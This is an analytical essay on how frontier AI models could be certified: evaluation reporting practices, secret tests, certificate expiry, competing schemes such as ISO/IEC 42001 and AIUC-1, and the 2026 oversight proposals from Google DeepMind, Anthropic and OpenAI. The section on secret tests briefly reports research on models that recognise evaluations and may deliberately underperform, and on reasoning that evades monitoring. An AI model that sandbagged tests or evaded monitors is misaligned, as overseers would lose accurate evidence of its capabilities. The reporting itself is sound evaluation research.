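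The scheme's rules would have to say whether the threshold applies to the score itself or to the top of its range. For a dangerous skill, the top of the range is the more cautious choice. A model that scored 45% on 100 tasks would then count as over the threshold, since its range reaches 55%. With 400 tasks, the top of the range for the same score would fall just under it. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests, which is probably good.

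### What the institutes and OpenAI want evaluators to report

The International Network brings together government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and from the European Union. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the network's points of agreement on 13 February 2026. NIST houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

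UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the details. Members agreed that evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
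- describe each test separately, including the elicitation
- state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- consider different languages and cultures

The members did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the measured skill could lead to harm, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. They also left open how much to publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous skill, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

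Alder and Birch could both comply with everything on the agreed list, including explaining how many tries they allowed, and their scores would still be 69 points apart. The network has usefully agreed that evaluators should explain their choices, but a certificate would require the network to make some of those choices itself. The question about whole systems matters most here, because customers buy a model together with its harness and filters.

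The network's guide, published in July, goes somewhat further. It calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but lets testers vary the instructions and settings when they want to measure each model's best performance. The guide excludes tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), tests of safeguards, and studies of whether people do better with a model's help. Developers rely on these kinds of evidence when they decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

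CAISI's draft practices, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, are also voluntary. The draft has three parts, on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers agents as well as language models, but only automated benchmarks. A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how to build assessments around each organisation's needs. That might suit a hospital choosing a product, but a scheme that compares developers must give them all the same test.

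OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, has the most concrete list. It asks third-party evaluators to disclose:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- what the tasks involve
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the elicitation methods
- the checks for cheating, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance

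OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. It also argues that different claims need different harnesses. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible setup. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a fixed set of them. To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage. A certifier making all three claims would probably need three rounds of testing.

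OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its own open-source harness, as an example of a shared setup for comparing coding agents. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that choice, since its harness may suit its own models best. Given the 37-point gap in Astra's scores, rivals would have good reason to insist on a neutral harness, or on publishing two results as ARC Prize does.

Most published results fall far short of OpenAI's list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Of the pairings of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Those cases may not be typical, but the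 disagreement suggests that a certifier should be wary of accepting a developer's own figure without rerunning the test.

### Secret tests, and models that recognise them

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so the answers to a public test can end up in the training data. A held-out test is one that the tester keeps secret from developers so that they cannot train a model to pass it.

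A partly secret test can also help detect leaks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 secret. A model that had memorised answers would probably do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the secret ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the secret ones may have been easier. A certifier could check whether they were easier by giving both sets to models from developers who had seen neither.

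A test becomes harder to keep secret every time someone uses it. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Epoch avoided this with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running it on another firm's servers, which is possible only when the developer releases the model's parameters. Even without the questions, a developer might submit many versions and keep whichever scored best, so a scheme would probably have to limit the number of submissions.

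Keeping test questions secret also hides their errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new edition of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals across the whole collection. A developer denied a certificate because of its results on the old edition would have had good grounds for appeal, and someone independent of the certifier would have needed to see the questions to judge the appeal.

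Governments can also run secret tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Testers can also write new questions after a model's training has finished, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench. Astra's score fell from 100% on the old test to 39.0% on the new one. Leaked answers may explain part of that gap, but OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in the new test may not allow a full attack, so the highest possible score is unknown.

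Even a perfectly secret test has limited value if the model can tell that it is a test. The model might behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly. The safety group Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by letting it learn that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the skill being tested. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs that it had recognised the test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in a version of the test that didn't mention those consequences.

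Apollo could see this only because OpenAI gave it access to the reasoning. That check may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. The International Network also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A certifier could therefore report any signs of recognition it found, but could not certify that the model hadn't recognised the test.

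### How long a result stays useful

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test no longer shows which is better, and people in the field call it saturated.

| Test | Best score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

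The launch scores come from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Neither row compares scores obtained under identical conditions. Epoch raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold in November 2025 and later corrected or removed 19 of the Tier 4 problems. The first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam had no search tools, though tools added only about 8 points to Mythos Preview's score, a small part of a 66-point rise.

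These figures give a rough idea of how long a certificate should last. Suppose a test is most useful while the best scores are between 20% and 80%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a top score of 31% in January 2026, and by September the record was 97.6%. At that pace, a little over 8 points a month, the best scores pass through the useful range in about seven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they rise 3 points a month, they take about 20 months. A one-year certificate would outlast the usefulness of the first test but not the second. Six months would be a sensible default, and the quarterly test updates that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed would fit within it.

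A certificate stating that a model *cannot* do something dangerous needs to expire, even though the model does not change during those months, because a better harness or cheaper computing can bring out skills that the first tester missed. A plain record, such as a score of 45% on a given date with a given harness and budget, can stand indefinitely. The automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose could also apply if someone published a much stronger harness.

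The certifier would also need a way to recall certificates when the test turns out to be wrong. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, regraded one, reran the other and changed the scores of several models. With 48 problems, each correction moved a score by about two points, enough to move a borderline model across a threshold.

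## Which certification schemes already compete, and what does that cost?

A company can already buy a certificate for its AI, but no major scheme certifies what a frontier model can do. Only two of the six arrangements compared here lead to a certificate: AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who writes the criteria | Who tests | Who pays | Certificates? |
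|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | Models, systems, applications and processes | Its members | Outside assessors, once criteria exist | Members | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing itself; it publishes good practice | The Forum and its member companies | Developers, on their own models | Member companies | No |
| AILuminate | Chatbots' replies to hazardous requests | MLCommons working groups | MLCommons | MLCommons' members and sponsors | No, grades |
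| AIUC-1 | AI agents | AIUC, with a group of security executives | AIUC, while an auditor checks controls | The company seeking the certificate | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | International standards committees | Accredited certification bodies | The company seeking the certificate | Yes |
| CAISI agreements | Frontier models | CAISI | CAISI | The US government | No |

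Many more frameworks exist. *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, draws on more than 50 frameworks for showing that an AI system deserves trust. MITRE found that they shared no scheme or vocabulary, and sorted their contents into 66 separate needs.

### The two certificates on sale

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 receives a process certificate, as described earlier. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors first review the company's documents and the design of its management system, then check how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return every year.

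National accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited the accounting firm Aprio from April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited the British certifier BSI.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has since released models that it treats as able to help people make biological weapons. The standard allows this because it sets no limit on a model's abilities. A certificate holder must have a system for managing such risks but largely decides for itself how much risk to accept.

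AIUC-1 involves much more testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, owns the standard and launched it in 2025. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), agents can browse the web and write and run code, so a badly behaved one can do damage that a chatbot cannot. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy.

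According to Schellman (2026), an American firm that was the first auditor to work with the standard, AIUC tests the agent against thousands of hostile scenarios and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. Sensiba, another auditor, says this evidence includes the code, settings and logs of the product in actual use. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

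The accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for an agent called aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that the agent went through more than 900 tests and the testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is a good result, but 900 tests cannot rule out a rare failure. Even if every test could have exposed a serious fault and none did, the true failure rate could still be about 0.33% (a standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of tests). At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a day would fail about 33 times. The real figure would probably be lower, because hostile tests are harder than ordinary requests.

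KPMG lists the makers of Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certificate holders. These companies sell products for uses such as coding, and a certificate for one of their agents does not show whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser treats the certificate as useful evidence but finds several weaknesses in how AIUC runs the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company applying for a certificate decides which part of its product to submit, and it also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificate, approves the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that if they certify bad agents, their own insurance business will pay for the losses. This gives AIUC a real incentive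 to be careful, but only about agents it insures and harms its policies cover.

AIUC has since partnered with an organisation with more standing, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the two organisations announced a joint certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partnership may give AIUC some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing, but AIUC would still have an interest in selling insurance.

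ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates compete less directly than their marketing suggests. KPMG obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2025 and its AIUC-1 certificate later. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, has both certificates and a SOC 2 report. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for both, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation around it.

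### Appia's attempt to make evidence reusable

The Appia Foundation is trying to spare companies from proving the same thing several times. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. Appia will write the detailed criteria that assessors need to check whether a company meets a general standard. For example, a standard may require a company to manage risk throughout the life of an AI system, but an assessor also needs to know which records to ask for and what would count as a failure.

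Appia is organising its specifications into two layers. Requirements and Guidance will set out what a company has to achieve, and Assessment Enablement will explain how to check whether it has. The specifications will also define shared names for the parts of an AI system. Nemko Digital points out that a language model, the changes a software firm makes to it, its connection to a business's systems and its final settings are separate parts, often from different companies. A test report is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell which of these parts the tester examined.

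Thirteen companies founded Appia. The Appia Foundation groups them by what they do:

- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their own industries
- Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, computing platforms or chip designs
- Nemko and Naaia assess AI systems or help companies comply with rules
- Armilla AI insures AI systems

Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Amazon are missing from Appia's founding list, and none of them appears to have joined since. Google and OpenAI are members, but Anthropic, their partner in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, apparently is not. These absences are weak evidence of opposition, because a company that objects to Appia and one that is waiting to see a draft might both stay out.

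Anyone may use Appia's specifications free of charge, though some will refer to ISO documents that users may have to buy. Only members write the specifications, so a developer that stays out gives up influence over them. General members help steer all of Appia's work, and contributing members take part in particular projects. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, none of whom are among the founders.

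Appia's members may want different things from it. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, talks about AI systems that make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, while OpenAI's Ann O'Leary hopes that Appia will turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into open specifications. A company that screens loan applications has little use for a virology test, so the members will have to decide how much effort to spend on dangerous capabilities.

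The part of Appia's design most relevant to frontier developers is "evidence pass-through". Suppose an employer buys recruitment software built on a large developer's model. The developer shows that the model meets the relevant criteria, for instance by documenting its tests and known faults. The software firm relies on that evidence and adds its own about how the product ranks applicants. The employer then only has to show that it has set up the software properly and that someone reviews the results. Each company remains responsible for its own part.

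A shared certification scheme could save a great deal of work, since thousands of products may depend on one model. According to *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*, a trade-press report, checking every component independently is slow and expensive, and regions, industries and customers often ask for separate paperwork.

But evidence about a model is reliable only if the customer uses the model as the assessor tested it. A software firm with a better harness than the assessor's could badly underestimate its own product, as Astra's two scores on the puzzle games suggest. Each customer would therefore have to compare its own setup with the assessor's. And if one assessor misjudges a popular model, every product that relies on the assessment has the same hidden fault.

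None of this is in operation yet. On launch day, Nemko Digital expected the detailed specifications in August 2026, but Appia does not appear to have published any by early December. Appia's Steering Committee has also not decided whether Appia will own certification schemes or leave that to others, and until it does, nobody can obtain an Appia certificate.

### Advice, grades and government tests

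The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body whose work is closest to dangerous capabilities. It says its research should enable, among other things, "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety." So far it has published reports on its members' practices, and developers are free to ignore the reports.

AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer. The first full version, launched in December 2024, covered twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime and hate speech, and graded chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades were relative to a reference system, so a chatbot graded Good gave roughly as many unsafe answers as that system did. MLCommons kept some of the test prompts secret.

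Like xAI's 2025 target for refusals, these grades measure a chatbot's behaviour, not the knowledge stored in its model. A business can learn something useful about the product from them, but a government worried that someone might steal the model would learn little.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, comes closest to testing what a capability certificate would cover. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have since backed government-led testing, and that Microsoft expects the findings to influence how it designs its products. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and its British counterpart with concrete improvements to the company's systems, after they assessed its models'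 capabilities and its safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI has advantages that a private certifier would struggle to match. It does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, and as a government body it can more easily bring in experts on weapons programmes who have security clearances. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it gives them findings rather than a pass or a fail. Developers decide how to respond, and customers may never learn what CAISI found.

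### The consortium that researchers proposed in 2023

None of these six bodies brings developers and independent evaluators together to decide who should test what. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium that would. They listed only six outside organisations that were evaluating frontier models for large-scale risks, and thought that those working with the leading developers concentrated on extreme dangers and neglected other harms to society. They argued that without coordination, evaluators would duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and developers would have perverse incentives.

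The proposed consortium would rank evaluations by need, delegate them to accredited evaluators and protect those evaluators' independence. It would also act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and regulators, who otherwise have to deal with one another separately. Six developers and six evaluators would need 36 agreements if each developer dealt with each evaluator directly, but only 12 if they all dealt with a single consortium.

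Gruetzemacher and colleagues set out steps for forming a consortium, from collecting comments and holding workshops to raising money and founding the organisation. Three years later, no consortium of that design appears to exist, although other bodies have taken on parts of its work. Government testers share methods through the International Network, developers share them through the Frontier Model Forum, and Appia has brought some developers together with certifiers and an insurer. But no one yet has the authority to identify gaps in testing and reassign groups to fill them. For example, if five groups were testing a model's hacking skills and none its chemistry skills, no one could assign one of the five to chemistry.

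### The price of doing the work five times

Suppose a developer wants approval from five schemes, and each takes 30 person-days of gathering documents, running tests and answering questions. If it starts afresh each time, the work takes 150 days. If it can reuse 60% of its evidence after the first scheme, each of the other four takes only 12 days, and the total falls to 78:

30 + 4 × (30 × 0.4) = 78

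Replacing all five schemes with one would reduce the total to 30 days, saving 120. Reusing evidence saves 72 days, or 60% as much, without closing any scheme. However many schemes there are, developers who can reuse 60% of their evidence get 60% of the labour savings of a merger. This is the best argument for Appia's approach, because persuading five organisations to accept the same documents is probably easier than persuading four of them to disband.

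The figures are invented, but large overlaps are plausible. Anthropic reports that the voluntary commitments it has made have "considerable overlap in their core requirements". AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and on NIST's guidance for managing AI risks. BSI certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, also offers the controls audit for AIUC-1. An auditor who handles both standards could collect many of the documents just once.

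Reuse also takes time, since someone has to work out which evidence meets which requirement. If that takes five days for each of the four later schemes, the total rises from 78 to 98 days. At 18 days each, the developer might as well start from scratch for each scheme. Common names for the parts of an AI system would make the matching easier, even if the schemes agreed on nothing else.

A large developer can easily spare 150 person-days. For a start-up with ten employees, that is about two-thirds of one person's working year, and the firm has to find that time twice a year if the certificates last only six months. Duplicate work therefore favours large companies, as does the effort of influencing the rules. OpenAI lists eight standards efforts that it takes part in besides Appia, and few small developers could send people to nine.

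Customers may lose more than developers do. A hospital might have to choose between three suppliers, one with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, one with an AIUC-1 certificate and one whose chatbot has a good grade from AILuminate. It could not use these results to rank the suppliers, because the first covers an organisation, the second an agent and the third a set of replies. The hospital would probably send all three its own questionnaire, adding to the paperwork that certification was supposed to reduce.

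Insurers have a similar problem. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, writes that insurers need to know how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost. If a failure has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $5 million, the expected annual loss is $100,000. Dawson doubts that anyone can derive such figures from a benchmark score or a company's governance policy.

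Dawson also argues that a proprietary framework is less likely than an open one to become the common basis for the market. That is reasonable, but Armilla and AIUC compete directly. Both sell AI insurance, and they back different sets of criteria, with AIUC owning a proprietary framework. Whichever set becomes the norm may bring its backer better data and more customers.

### When more certifiers make a mistake more likely

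Several certifiers can catch one another's errors, but they also give a developer more chances to find a lenient one. Suppose five certifiers examine a model that ought to fail, and each has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single certifier. A developer benefits from this difference if it needs only one certificate and doesn't have to disclose its failures.

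If customers insist on all five certificates, the chance that the bad model passes falls to 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if each certifier also wrongly fails 10% of good models, only 59% of good models would pass all five. Requiring three passes out of five would be more sensible, since a bad model would pass slightly less than 1% of the time, and a good model would fail at the same rate.

Whether five schemes are safer than one depends mostly on what buyers and regulators require. At present they require very little, and developers can choose which scheme to use. A simple remedy would be a public register in which certifiers recorded every application, including failed and withdrawn ones. Developers would dislike it, and a certifier that joined alone might lose business to the others.

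The calculation also assumes that the certifiers make different mistakes, which is doubtful for existing schemes. AIUC-1 borrows from ISO/IEC 42001, and some of the same firms audit both. MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, and the Cloud Security Alliance now recognises companies with AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry. KPMG, which has passed AIUC-1 certification, is joining the consortium of security executives that helps to shape the standard. None of this is improper, and borrowing good ideas saves time, but a buyer who sees two marks on a product should not assume that two groups reached the same conclusion independently. If all five certifiers in the example made exactly the same mistakes, requiring every certificate would still let through 10% of bad models.

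Evidence pass-through has the same drawback, because reusing more evidence reduces the work of certification but makes the verdicts less independent. A sensible compromise would be to reuse what is easy to verify, such as security records and descriptions of the model, and repeat the few tests where a mistake could be dangerous. In the example above, a developer might repeat a five-day hacking test for each of the four later schemes. That would add 20 days to the 78, a modest increase for four more chances to find something the first tester missed.

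Separate tests also make it harder to train a model specifically to pass. With only one test, a developer can gain a lot by preparing for it, even without seeing the questions. If several certifiers each keep their own secret test of the same skill, a model that scores 90% on one and 60% on the others will attract attention, though the certifiers would first have to check that the tests were equally difficult.

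Nobody yet knows the best way to certify a frontier model, which is another reason not to settle on one scheme too early. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, whereas ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes this fast, but it makes last year's certificate hard to compare with this year's. With both approaches in use, buyers can compare how well the certificates predict problems, provided that someone records what goes wrong with certified products.

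## How did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic come to plan a joint standards body?

All three companies first looked to the US government. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for overseeing frontier models, and the Trump administration considered one of its own. When the federal plan stalled, the companies reportedly decided to create a body without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Almost everything the public knows about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet, The Information.

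### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for giving the government early access to powerful models. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days would end when those partners received the model, so officials might have access well before the public.

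The length of that period had been contentious. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after it had invited leading AI executives.

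The order's criterion for frontier models is hacking ability alone. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test, how skilled a model must be before the order covers it. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit. Officials would therefore have no power under this order to stop the release of a model they considered dangerous.

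The government soon used a different power, export controls. An order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

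Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". A developer might prefer a standing procedure, even a demanding one, because a company can plan a launch around a 30-day review but not around an order that might arrive at any time.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

In his 10 June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding rules, which would go much further than voluntary access. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody could yet tell exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability convinced him that the time for binding rules had come.

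Under Amodei's plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Either way, the government would decide how to act on the results and could block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and said it intended to support the proposal with substantial funding.

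OpenAI made two proposals, one for the United States and one for the world. The US proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June, would build on the testing that CAISI already does and on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a deployment. The two companies thus disagreed in June about whether a regulator should have that power.

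Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested an international forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that heads of government and AI executives discussed the idea over lunch at the G7 summit on 17 June. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and businesses present were coming together behind it, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

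Altman called for a US-led international forum on AI standards in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the article at length. The forum would bring together governments and independent experts, set standards, analyse what models can do, and act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. The precedents Altman cites include global aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.

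A forum would find it hard to tell whether a company was keeping to the rules. Inspectors can look at an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but SiliconANGLE points out that developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. The forum's main penalty, loss of access to American models, would also worry a country with no frontier developer far more than one with several. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer, provided that the standards were enforceable and that governments and civil society helped write them.

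### Hassabis's standards body, mechanism by mechanism

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, after months of briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival developers. It proposes a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis likewise wanted federal oversight.

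**Which models count.** A model is "Frontier-class" if it scores above certain thresholds on benchmarks that the Standards Body chooses and regularly updates. A company with such a model becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, maintain strong security and pay for enough safety research. The rules could apply to any frontier model from any country, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Weaker models, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

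Amodei's threshold, based on computing power, is easier to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it could miss a smaller model that better methods had made just as capable. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch that model, but if the body raises the thresholds as the best models improve, a model that counted as frontier in 2026 might be exempt in 2028 despite being just as dangerous. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities. To catch such models, the body would have to tie at least some thresholds to a fixed level of danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their biology thresholds.

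Under Hassabis's wording, developers would at first voluntarily share models for review for up to 30 days before release, so a developer could hand over a model five days before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as *at least* 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment. A benchmark may take days, but a study of whether novices do better at laboratory work with a model's help would probably not fit into even a full month.

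The reviewers would examine AI models' skills in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also test whether an AI agent tries to get around its safeguards or shows signs of deception. They would check for good practices, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and written reasoning that people can read. These checks cover more than the executive order's hacking test, and they mix evidence about capabilities, safeguards and developers' conduct.

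Hassabis suggests revising the evaluations perhaps every quarter at first, and replacing those on which models already score near the top. With quarterly revisions, if developers submitted models evenly through the year and each review took 30 days, about a third of each quarter's reviews (30 days out of 91) would be under way when the tests changed. The body would need to specify whether the old or new version applied, or developers would time their submissions to get the easier one.

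The body would first develop tests in consultation with the developers, so the companies being tested would know a good deal about them. Later, once it had enough expertise, it would write its own held-out tests and keep them secret. Hassabis gives no date for this.

Most of the body's funding would come from industry. Hassabis says it would have to be substantial, because the body must attract excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

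The essay promises seats on the board for independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In the Axios interview, Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry and government. The essay does not say who would appoint the independent members, and the board would be much less independent if the companies chose them.

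Under Hassabis's plan, the assessments would start as voluntary. Once they had proved "effective and robust", they could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This is the most important step in the plan and the least detailed. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. If the Standards Body decided, it would be grading its own work and expanding its own power, but if the developers decided, they could delay the requirement for years.

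Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero, saw the same weakness. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Bengio also wanted independent audits to check that companies had met the standards.

If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. No company would then have to slow down alone, which Anthropic feared when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Hassabis mentions this power in half a sentence and does not explain how the body would detect a company that ignored the agreement.

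### Who could stop a release

| Plan | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14409 | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The government, from the start |
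| Altman's international forum | The forum's experts would analyse capabilities and risks | Unclear; the forum could limit access to models and markets |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the disagreement as being about whether the government should be the sole final referee. In the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, federal law would presumably keep any model that failed the test off the market, but the Standards Body would write the test and set the pass mark. So an organisation funded mostly by developers would hold much of the power that Amodei would give to the state.

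If testers found that a new model could help a skilled team develop a novel pathogen, officials could forbid its release the same day under Amodei's plan. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the body could tell the developer what it had found, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's domestic blueprint would also leave that decision to the developer, since the evaluator would have no veto. The developer might well do the right thing, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's release, but it would be acting under its own rules.

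Kahn points out that a rule about the US market would cover foreign companies that want American customers, and that other countries might come to rely on the results, as many drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. Such a rule still would not reach a model that a foreign government built for its own army. Altman's forum is meant for that sort of problem but has the weakest means of enforcement.

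### What the July endorsers said

Hassabis's essay drew unusual praise from competitors. Kahn, Axios and The Information recorded these responses:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful".
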